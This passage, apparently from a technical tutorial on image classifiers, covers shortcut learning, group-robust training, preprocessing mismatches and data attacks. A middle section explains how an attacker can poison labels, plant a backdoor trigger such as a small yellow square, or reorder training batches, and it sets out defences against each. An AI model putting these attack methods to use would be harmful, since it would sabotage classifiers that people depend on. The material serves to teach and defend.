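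Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut the error rate to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones. This suggests that the surroundings caused many of the errors, though cropping also makes a small animal larger in the picture. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new places. Lighting, viewing angle and camera model also vary between places, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the background.

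Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, controlled the background directly by placing birds from one set of photographs on pictures of land or water from another. The task in this dataset, Waterbirds, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), 73% of the training images show landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. The last group has 56 of the 4,795 images.

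The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but did not learn enough from those 56 that carried over to new images.

When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the network averaged 93.8% accuracy on test images but only 6.7% on its worst group. The background rule in the cow example scored similarly, with 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. This suggests that the network learns the background first and memorises the exceptions later, much like the linear probe, although the learning rate also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut.

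The same pattern also appears in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. A network trained to tell blond from dark hair averaged 94.8% accuracy but reached only 41.1% on its worst group.

More recent runs of standard training on Waterbirds give similar results. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%. This falls to 46.4% in a harder version of the dataset, where every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. No image in that training set contradicts the background rule, so reweighting the images cannot make the rule less accurate on them.

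### Texture against shape

A shortcut can also be part of the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these answers, 95.9% of those from people matched the shape, while 77.9% of those from ResNet-50 matched the texture.

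ImageNet seems to let classifiers rely on texture instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines. Its five highest-scoring classes included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. They then repainted the pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the same design was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, its top-five accuracy was 10.0%.

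A standard ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of the conflict cases, up from 22%. The architecture was the same, so the change came from the training images. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised it to 76.7%.

Two later papers dispute the extent of the texture bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the hybrid pictures spread the texture over the whole image, including the background. They add that people in the original study answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

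Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small-scale shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks depended mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence.

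However, the two treatments aren't equally strong. By the paper's measures, smoothing of this kind leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question the shape score because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they named the texture in 21% of the hybrid pictures and the shape in 4%. When they could choose only among the test's own categories, the figures were 30% and 20%. Going by these averages, changing the answer format alone lowers texture's share of the shape and texture answers from 84%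 to 60%.

So the claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature looks doubtful. Even if it were true, the retraining result would still hold. Geirhos and colleagues changed which cue predicted the label in the training images, and the same network learned a different cue.

### Marks left by hospitals and scanners

In medical images, the background includes traces of equipment and paperwork. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on marks specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the marks predicted the diagnosis. Other networks predicted cancer from how particular laboratories stained their samples.

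*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces shortcut cues to scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital routines. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists known examples, including the make of an MRI scanner, the ink that surgeons draw on skin, and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. Networks can also pick up cues that people don't notice, so people won't find every shortcut by looking through the images.

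Signs of treatment can also become shortcuts. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Popular X-ray collections contain many images taken after doctors had inserted a chest drain, and a network can learn to look for the drain. Such a classifier detects patients who have already been treated, so its weak group is untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

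A network can also miss useful information when the images contain no such mark. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues imaged the same prostate tissue twice, once with conventional stains and once in ten bands of infrared light, which carry more chemical information. They trained ResNet-50s to find tumours, keeping each patient's images in either the training or the test set. Accuracy was 83.9% with the stained images and 76.4% with the infrared ones.

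The infrared images did contain the missing information. When Oh and colleagues used a network to convert them into imitation stained images, a classifier trained on the results reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the infrared images themselves. When they reduced each image to its average colour, the classifiers for stained images lost more than 20% of their accuracy, while the infrared ones lost less than 0.5%. The infrared networks had in effect learned to read the average colour, an easy cue that worked well enough that they made little use of the tissue's structure.

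### Balancing the classes changes what a score means

Medical collections often have a second sampling problem because the disease is rare. If 1% of the training images show it, a classifier that always predicts "healthy" is 99% accurate. Developers therefore often rebalance the classes by showing the rare class more often or giving its images a larger weight in the loss. When each class counts for 50%, the classifier can no longer do well by always predicting "healthy".

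Rebalancing doesn't remove shortcuts. The cows and camels were balanced from the start, at 1,000 each, and the background rule still won.

It also changes the scores. Suppose a network trained on equal classes gives an X-ray a score of 0.90 for the disease, and suppose its scores are accurate probabilities for such a balanced collection. The odds are 0.90 to 0.10, or 9 to 1. Because the classes were equally common in training, the whole factor of 9 comes from the image. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

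$$\frac{1}{99} \times 9 = \frac{1}{11}, \qquad \frac{1/11}{1 + 1/11} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 9,900 are healthy. If 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones have images like this one, then 90 sick and 990 healthy patients have such images. Of those 1,080 patients, 8.3% are sick.

For any number of classes, developers can make this prior correction by adding $\ln(\pi'_k/\pi_k)$ to the logit of class $k$ before the softmax, where $\pi_k$ is the class's share in training and $\pi'_k$ is its share in use. With two classes, the correction moves the threshold but doesn't change how the images rank from least to most suspicious. In the clinic, an image needs a score of 0.99 from the balanced network before the probability of disease reaches 50%.

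The correction requires knowing how common the class is in use. If 5% of patients have the disease instead of 1%, the same score of 0.90 means a probability of 0.32. The correction also assumes that images within each class look the same in training and in use. That assumption fails at a clinic whose patients arrive earlier, with milder disease, and no adjustment for class frequency can correct for the difference.

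### Resampling, reweighting and worst-group training

The remedy for weak groups is to balance the combinations of label and background. In the cow example, resampling draws from the four groups equally often, so each cow on sand appears 19 times as often as each cow on grass. Reweighting keeps the original sampling but multiplies the loss of each unusual image by 19. With either method, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50% on the balanced data, below that of the shape rule.

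Both methods require someone to know the shortcut and to record the background of every training image. They can also fail in a network large enough to memorise the training set. Once the network fits every training image, the losses are close to zero, so multiplying them by 19 has little effect. Developers could instead discard images from the common groups until all four groups are the same size, but that would leave only 200 of the 2,000 images here, and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds.

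Sagawa and colleagues studied a third method, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$. After each training step, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the group's loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the four groups start at 0.25 each, with a loss of 0.1 on the two usual groups and 2.0 on the two unusual ones. If all four update at once with a step size of 1, the weights become 0.065 for each usual group and 0.435 for each unusual one. The next step mostly improves the unusual groups, and their weights decline as their losses fall.

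Group DRO needs the same group labels as reweighting, though only for training and tuning, and is just as vulnerable to memorisation. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. Adding a much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting every training image and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Without group DRO, the same penalty cut the Waterbirds figure to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image stops fitting the rare group first.

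Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. The amount added for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times the amount added for the largest group. This brought accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 90.5%.

A final comparison tuned every method on worst-group accuracy (all figures in percent):

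| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Most of the gain comes from using the group labels at all. Group DRO beats equal sampling by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, which is two standard errors at most. The loss in average accuracy is expected because the background helps on test images with the usual mix of groups. A developer who is sure the mix will never change might reasonably keep the shortcut.

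None of the three methods helps with a group that has no training images, because there is nothing to weight, and none protects against a shortcut that nobody has identified. Even with the right groups, the network may not learn the whole object. Heat maps in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) show a network trained with group DRO responding to only parts of the bird, though such maps are suggestive at best.

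Other methods try to work without group labels. CVaR DRO concentrates on the training images with the highest losses. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time, one of them deliberately biased, and gives more weight in the other's training to images that are hard for the biased one. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 73.1% for CVaR DRO and 79.1% for LfF. These figures are 58.0% and 61.5% when the training images contain no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background.

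Developers can also change the images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to separate birds from their backgrounds, so that software can swap the backgrounds. This requires 287 hand-labelled masks instead of a group label for each image, but someone must still suspect that the classifier relies on the background.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adds a pretraining stage that makes a vision-language model less sensitive to backgrounds. The paper reports more than 90% accuracy on the worst group even when the training images contain no exceptions, which it claims is a record. A comparison method given the same amount of data did worse when the training images included exceptions, so the extra data can't explain the whole gain. The pretraining stage, too, was built for one known kind of shortcut.

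Which images represent a group matters as well as how many there are. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to choose a small training set from a large one. On Waterbirds, a random choice gave 52.3% accuracy on the worst group. The paper's method raised the share of birds on the unusual background to 18.8%. Random subsets with that same mix gave 63.7%, which was still lower than the method's result. With the mix held fixed, choosing easy examples gave 64.0%, while choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which eliminated the benefit of the better mix.

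*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) reports a similar effect in a controlled experiment on bar charts, in which networks estimated the ratio between two bars after training on a limited selection of ratios. When few different ratios were available, networks were more accurate and consistent if the ratios were spread evenly over the range than if they were chosen at random. Choosing ratios from the same range but as far as possible from the test values made the networks less reliable. The task was estimation, not classification, but the experiment shows that someone who controls the selection of training data can make a network less reliable without altering any images.

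### Poisoning, backdoors and batch order

An attacker who can alter the training set can also mount a poisoning attack, adding or changing examples so that the finished classifier makes errors. This may require little access. If developers gather pictures from the web, anyone who publishes pictures there may be able to add to the training set. Changing labels requires a dishonest or compromised labeller.

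Random damage to training data understates the harm such an attack can do. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) altered the letters of DNA sequences at random and trained four kinds of classifier on the results. Accuracy fell steadily until the chance of altering each letter reached about 75%, then collapsed. DNA has four letters, so at roughly that rate the altered sequences become pure noise. The classifiers tolerated so much damage because the errors had no common direction, but an attacker can choose errors that all push a classifier in the same direction.

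In the cow example, suppose an attacker relabels the 50 cows on sand as camels and the 50 camels on grass as cows. This changes 5% of the labels. The background rule's accuracy on the training set rises from 95% to 100%, and the shape rule's falls from 90% to 86%. A test set split off at random after the attack has the same false labels, so the background rule will score better there too. Only pictures collected and labelled separately would reveal the problem.

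A backdoor is a shortcut planted on purpose. Suppose an attacker adds 40 pictures of cows on grass to the training set, each with a small yellow square in the corner and the label "camel". The background rule gets all 40 wrong. A network that also learns "yellow square means camel" gets them right, so learning the square lowers the training loss. No clean picture contains the square, so accuracy on clean test images stays at 95%. The attacker can later make the network call any cow a camel by adding a yellow square to the picture.

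Researchers therefore need two numbers to evaluate a backdoor. Clean accuracy shows whether an ordinary test would raise suspicion, and the attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the images given to the classifier in use. A contractor who trains the whole network for a customer has a simpler route, since they can plant the trigger without leaving a trace in the customer's own data.

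The first defence is to control where images and labels come from. Checking a sample by hand works only if poisoned pictures are common enough to appear in it. The 40 pictures make up 2% of the enlarged cow-and-camel collection, so a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 86% of the time. In a collection of a million pictures, only 0.4% of such samples would include any of the 40. The reviewer must also recognise what is wrong, and an attacker may be able to prepare pictures that show the poison only after the software has resized them.

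Other defences work on the trained network. Defenders can search for a small pattern that makes the network assign the same label to pictures of every class, or continue training on images they trust to try to overwrite the backdoor. Neither is guaranteed to work, because a search can miss a trigger of an unexpected form and further training may leave some of the backdoor in place.

Filtering out training images with unusually high losses conflicts with the remedies for weak groups. A network that relies on backgrounds can have a high loss on a correctly labelled picture of a cow on sand, just as it can on a mislabelled image, so the filter would delete the examples most needed in training. Methods that give extra weight to high-loss images would also give extra weight to mislabelled ones. Group labels don't solve this problem, because a small group with many false labels keeps a high loss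 and gets more weight under group DRO. Someone has to inspect the images to distinguish labelling errors from correctly labelled images that the network gets wrong.

Attackers can even manipulate training by changing only the order of the batches, without altering any image or label. This works because each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so recent batches count for more. For example, a parameter $w$ might move a tenth of the way towards each number it receives, with fifty of the numbers being −1 and fifty being +1. If they arrive in random order, $w$ ends up fluctuating around their average of 0. If all the −1s come first, $w$ ends at 0.99.

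The same principle applies to real networks, which have millions of parameters. An attacker could put one class last, or choose clean images whose combined effect on the parameters resembles that of a poisoned batch. The attacker needs control over the software that shuffles and delivers the images, or over its random numbers. Knowing the network, or having a surrogate for it, helps the attacker choose a harmful order.

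Checking the dataset will not reveal the attack, because the images and labels are intact. Developers can instead generate the order of the images from a seed that the data-loading software cannot influence, record the seed, and repeat part of the training to confirm that the results match. They can also test whether the batches look random. With equal numbers of cows and camels, a random batch of 32 pictures will be all cows less than once in four billion draws. This test catches crude attacks but not one that keeps the classes balanced within each batch, so controlling the shuffling is the better protection.

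## How decoding, resizing and cropping change a prediction

Even when photographs come from the same source as the training images, the numbers that reach the network may differ. A test score applies to the preparation $g$ that the developers used, but a product may use another, $h$. This happens easily because developers often train on graphics cards with one set of software libraries, then run the classifier on phones, cameras or specialised chips with another.

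*SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark for such mismatches, provides a historical baseline. Its developers trained classifiers on ImageNet pictures that NVIDIA's DALI library had decoded and resized. They then changed the processing at test time and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost:

| Network | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resizer, average | Resizer, worst | Colour conversion | 8-bit numbers | All combined |
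|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet (for microcontrollers) | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 9.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 3.95 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 2.89 |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 81.32% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 4.93 |

Most single changes lower accuracy by about a point or less. Together they lower ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.95 points, to below that of the smaller ResNet-34. MCUNet, the smallest model, loses 9.97 points with all the changes combined and 9.31 with the worst resizer alone.

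### Decoding

A JPEG file describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes and checks. When a camera saves the file, it rounds the weights, and many weights of the finest patterns become zero. A decoder adds the patterns up again. It computes the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$ of a block as

$$f[m,n]=\sum_{k=0}^{7}\sum_{l=0}^{7}\alpha(k)\,\alpha(l)\,F(k,l)\cos\frac{(2m+1)\pi k}{16}\cos\frac{(2n+1)\pi l}{16}$$

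where $F(k,l)$ is the stored weight of a pattern and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant.

Some decoders use faster approximations of this sum, so their pixels differ slightly. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained on images decoded with Pillow, a common image library, scored 76.43% when tested with Pillow and 75.31% with FFmpeg, a video tool. Another ResNet-50, trained with FFmpeg, scored 76.32% with FFmpeg and 75.73% with Pillow. Each network scored higher with the decoder used in its training, so neither decoder is worse for every network.

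Decoders also differ in which files they can read. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (Iglovikov and Kosarevsky, 2026) compared the speed of 12 decoders. One rejected 276 WhatsApp pictures that contained an empty table. Only three returned an ordinary RGB picture when given a JPEG with four colour components instead of three. These two checks are narrow and don't measure accuracy, but a program that silently skips unreadable files would lose many pictures from one source, which is a sampling problem.

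Websites and messaging apps often resize pictures and save them again, which repeats the loss. *Déjà VAE* (2026) measures the effect on detectors of AI-generated images, which are two-class classifiers. In one test set, generated and real pictures differed in size and proportions, so a detector could use size to tell them apart. Matching the sizes lowered the detection rates, mostly because it required an extra resize and JPEG save.

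### How resizing works

Shrinking an 896 by 896 pixel image to 224 by 224 leaves one new pixel for every 16 old ones. Resizing methods differ in how many of those 16 they use.

Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, divides resizing into four steps. The software projects each new pixel onto the old picture, collects the old pixels near that point, gives each a weight that depends on its distance, and adds up the weighted values. For a single row of pixels, this gives

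$$d_p = \sum_m w(G_p - m)\, s_m, \qquad G_p = \beta p + \frac{\beta-1}{2}$$

where $s_m$ are the old pixels and $d_p$ the new ones. The scaling ratio $\beta$ is the old width divided by the new one, so it is 4 in this example. The function $w$ is the kernel, and its width $\sigma$ is the number of old pixels it spans.

Shrinking a row of pixels by a factor of four puts new pixels 0 and 1 at positions 1.5 and 5.5 in the old row. A bilinear kernel two pixels wide averages old pixels 1 and 2 to get new pixel 0, and old pixels 5 and 6 to get new pixel 1. Old pixels 0, 3, 4 and 7 have no effect on either.

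*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein et al.) shows that a resizer reads at most $(\sigma/\beta)^2$ of the pixels in a square picture, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width and $\beta$ is the old side length divided by the new one. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one old pixel for each new one, has a kernel width of 1. In the example, where $\beta$ is 4, it reads 50,176 of 802,816 pixels, or 6.25%. Bilinear resizing, with a kernel width of 2, reads 25%.

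Skipping pixels can create false patterns, an effect called aliasing. Suppose the brightness of a striped shirt rises and falls every five pixels, and the resizer keeps every fourth pixel. The samples at positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 fall 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 pixels into a cycle. One cycle therefore takes five samples, or 20 original pixels, so the shirt appears to have stripes four times as broad. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a pattern needs at least two samples per cycle, so the finest pattern that the small picture can represent repeats every eight original pixels.

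Smoothing before sampling prevents most of this. If the stripes follow a sine wave, first averaging four neighbouring pixels cuts the contrast of the false stripes to a quarter, and a bilinear kernel stretched to eight pixels cuts it to about 5%. The shirt then fades to an almost even tone, so the real stripes are lost but false ones hardly show. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) illustrates how closely shrinking a picture with bicubic interpolation resembles blurring it.

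Libraries differ in whether they stretch the kernel. Quiring and colleagues inspected the source code of three libraries and found that, for bicubic resizing, OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 used a kernel four pixels wide at every scaling ratio, while Pillow 6.0 used one $4\beta$ pixels wide, or 16 pixels in the example. According to Shocher, Pillow still widens its kernels, as do JAX and PyTorch when their antialiasing option is on, but OpenCV 5.0's bicubic kernel still has a fixed width. Two programs can therefore both perform bicubic resizing correctly and produce different pictures. An attacker can exploit a narrow kernel by altering only the pixels it uses.

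The choice of resizing method sometimes makes no difference. *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026) describes a project that used bilinear resizing in training and area resizing, which takes an unweighted average of the pixels covered, in a test. The two methods gave identical results on all 145 original images because the software halved each image from 512 pixels to 256. Every new pixel therefore landed midway between two old ones, which made the bilinear weights equal. At other ratios, the two methods can give different results.

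### What a different resizer costs

*SysNoise* includes a cross-comparison in which ResNet-50s trained with one resizer and were tested with others. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Resizer in training | Test: Pillow bilinear | Test: Pillow nearest-neighbour | Test: OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 72.17 | 75.35 |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 74.87 | 75.99 | 76.00 |
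| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 75.27 | 76.68 |
| Random mix | 76.15 | 75.88 | 76.44 |

The network trained on Pillow's smoothed pictures lost 4.4 points on nearest-neighbour pictures, while the network trained on nearest-neighbour pictures lost only 1.1 points on Pillow's. Perhaps training on aliased pictures teaches a network to discount the false patterns that aliasing creates. The OpenCV row fits this explanation, because OpenCV's narrow bilinear kernel lets some aliasing through and the network trained on its pictures lost only 1.4 points on nearest-neighbour pictures.

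More recently, Shocher shrank 50 photographs from 2,047 pixels wide to 255, either directly or in five steps, as an app might when it makes a thumbnail from another thumbnail. Depending on the resizing method, the five-step route changed the predicted class for 2% to 34% of the crops with ResNet-18, and for 2% to 44% with MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network for phones. Pillow's Lanczos method, which has a wide kernel, changed the fewest predictions for both networks.

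The experiment had no labels, so some of the changed predictions may have been corrections. Shocher also added random noise of the same overall strength to the directly resized pictures, and the noise often changed at least as many predictions. Resizing therefore matters because it happens to every picture, not because classifiers are unusually sensitive to it.

### Colour conversion and cropping

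Many video chips store brightness separately from colour. The NV12 format needs 12 bits per pixel instead of 24, because each block of four pixels shares two 8-bit colour values. A sharp edge between red and green keeps its change in brightness, but the colours can bleed into each other.

Rounding changes some colours even without this sharing. Under the standard formulas, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 30 and 30 becomes a brightness of 85 and colour values of 103 and 203. Converting back gives 200, 29 and 30. In the SysNoise experiments, colour conversion lowered the accuracy of the convolutional networks by at most 0.26 points and that of the transformers by 0.46 to 1.21 points. The benchmark does not show why the transformers lose more.

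Cropping discards whatever lies near the edge. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) compares two ways of preparing images of cuneiform signs, the wedge-shaped characters of ancient Mesopotamia. A ResNet-18 reached 58.72% accuracy when each whole image was squeezed into a square, but 33.99% when the shorter side was resized and the image was cropped. The second procedure also added random crops and mirroring during training, so the drop can't be attributed to cropping at test time alone. The comparison does show that a procedure designed for ordinary photographs can work poorly on images in which every edge and direction matters.

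Squeezing an image keeps its edges but distorts its proportions. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), networks trained on hospital ultrasound images measured fetal heads in images from a cheap handheld probe. Their average error was 49.45 mm when the software squeezed the images and 16.59 mm when it kept the proportions and padded the images with blank borders (letterboxing). Measuring a head depends more directly on proportions than most classification does.

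Two correct crops can also differ by a pixel. Resizing Grace Hopper's portrait to a width of 232 pixels gives a height of 271.9, which becomes 272 if the software rounds and 271 if it drops the fraction. The central crop then starts 24 rows from the top if the height is 272, but 23.5 rows if it is 271, which requires another rounding rule. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026), which compares the speed of eight image pipelines, cautions that using the same recipe doesn't guarantee identical pixels, because crop offsets, padding, interpolation and arithmetic can differ.

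### Normalisation and numerical precision

Normalisation discards almost nothing, but a mistake in it can ruin every prediction. A red value of 128 should become

$$\frac{128/255 - 0.485}{0.229} = 0.07$$

If a programmer forgets the division by 255, a red value of 128 becomes $(128-0.485)/0.229 = 557$. Correct red values lie between −2.12 and 2.25, so the network receives an input hundreds of times too large. If two parts of the program each divide by 255, every red value ends up between −2.12 and −2.10, and the network receives an almost uniformly black image for every picture. Neither mistake necessarily causes an error message, because the input still has the right shape and the softmax still returns probabilities.

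Numerical precision determines how finely a network can represent values. Training usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 23 bits for the fraction. 16-bit numbers have 10, and switching to them barely reduced accuracy in the SysNoise tests.

Many small devices use 8-bit integers, which allow only 256 levels. If a layer's values range from −10 to 10, the levels are about 0.08 apart and 0.30 is rounded to 0.31. If one rare value widens the range to between −100 and 100, the levels are about 0.8 apart and 0.30 is rounded to 0. SysNoise reports that using 8-bit integers lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.06 points on its own, but by 1.09 points when added to other mismatches. Testing one change at a time can therefore understate the loss.

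Chips can also disagree about the shape of a layer. ResNets contain a pooling layer that slides a window three pixels wide across a grid of 112 columns, moves it two columns at a time and keeps the largest value. With one column of padding on each side, the formula for the number of output columns gives

$$\frac{112 - 3 + 2}{2} + 1 = 56.5$$

Some hardware rounds this down to 56 and some rounds it up to 57. Rounding up in models trained with rounding down lowered accuracy by 1.24 points for ResNet-50 and 2.40 points for ResNet-18.

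### Making a classifier tolerate the mismatch

General methods for making classifiers robust gave little protection in *SysNoise*. Data augmentation helped against changes of decoder and pooling rule but not against changes of resizer or precision. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, increased the losses for 80% of the mismatches. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network during use to make its predictions more certain, also increased losses. For ResNet-50, changing the decoder caused an average loss of 0.98 points without this adaptation and 4.81 points with it.

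Training on the expected variation worked better. When the software chose a resizer at random during training, ResNet-50 averaged 76.16% accuracy over six test resizers, compared with 74.46% after training with Pillow bilinear alone. Its accuracy on Pillow bilinear fell by 0.4 points. The developer must know which resizers the product might use, and the experiment does not show how well the network would handle a resizer it had not seen in training.

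The simpler remedy is to use the same preprocessing code when testing the classifier and when serving users. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) describes one shared function that pads, resizes and normalises every picture in both settings.

Developers must also test the image-processing path that the product uses. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) describes an edge device, a small computer that processes pictures on site. The evaluation script decodes each bird from its own image file, while the deployed system crops birds from a video frame that another program has already decoded. The study compares the speed of the two paths, not their accuracy, but an evaluation that uses only the image files would miss any fault in the video path.

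### Why a shift of one pixel can change the class

Starting a crop one row lower shifts the whole picture by one pixel. A person would not notice, but the shift can change the predicted class because networks also shrink their feature grids, often by keeping every second value.

Suppose a filter responds to an edge and produces the row 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the network keeps only the values at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, the result is 0, 0, 0, 0 and the edge is lost. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the 8 moves to position 4 and the result is 0, 0, 8, 0. Later layers can amplify this difference.

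Smoothing the original and shifted rows before sampling makes the results more alike. A simple smoothing filter replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. After sampling, the original row becomes 0, 2, 2, 0 and the shifted row becomes 0, 0, 4, 0. Both contain the edge and add up to 4, so a later layer that averages the row gets the same result. However, smoothing makes the edge's position less precise.

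Vision transformers have a coarser version of the problem. Dividing an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels is equivalent to sampling every 16 pixels, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Many transformers also add a position encoding to each patch, which makes the computation depend on a fixed grid.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured how shifting a picture affects XCiT, a family of transformers that produces its patches with a few convolutional layers. After a random shift, the smaller model kept its prediction for 83.7% of ImageNet test pictures and the larger one for 91.4%. They also tried all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction and counted a picture as correct only if every shift gave the right class. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9%, and the larger one's from 82.0% to 70.9%. A single one-pixel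 shift would change fewer predictions than this worst case.

The alias-free version removes fine detail before each sampling step and smooths around the network's nonlinear functions, which can create new fine detail. It also uses a form of attention that treats shifted pictures consistently. The network shrinks the picture in several small steps because one strong smoothing step before cutting the patches would have removed too much detail. Worst-case accuracy was 69.9% for the smaller model and 81.3% for the larger one, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. However, training the larger model took 487 hours instead of 69.

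In these tests, pixels that left one side of the picture reappeared on the other, which doesn't happen with a camera. Michaeli and Soudry therefore also tested crops in which content leaves the frame. The alias-free model again did better than the standard transformers, but its predictions were no longer almost perfectly consistent.

### Training and test resolution

Objects can appear at different sizes in training and in use, even if the network always receives 224 by 224 pixels. During training, random resized cropping, a common augmentation, selects a region covering 8% to 100% of the picture and resizes it to that size. At test time, the software often resizes the whole picture to 256 pixels and then crops the centre.

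An object 100 pixels wide in a square picture 500 pixels wide is 51 pixels wide after the test procedure. In a training crop that covers a quarter of the picture, and so has a side of 250 pixels, the same object is 90 pixels wide after resizing. If crops are equally likely to cover any share of the area between 8% and 100%, the object's average width in training is about 70 pixels, or 36% more than at test time.

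A network trained this way may therefore do better on test pictures somewhat larger than 224 pixels. Convolutional networks can usually process them without modification, because their filters slide over a grid of any size and a later layer averages the results. Enlarging the whole picture restores the object's size in pixels, but the object still fills a smaller share of the frame than it did in the training crops. For a transformer with 16-pixel patches, going from 224 to 304 pixels increases the number of patches from 196 to 361. The network has no trained position codes for the new grid, so developers have to interpolate them from the old ones.

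Reducing the resolution to save time on a small device makes the mismatch worse. If the device scales the test procedure down to 160-pixel inputs, the same object is about 37 pixels wide, roughly half its average width in training. Accuracy measured at 224 pixels doesn't apply to that device.

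## Image-scaling attacks

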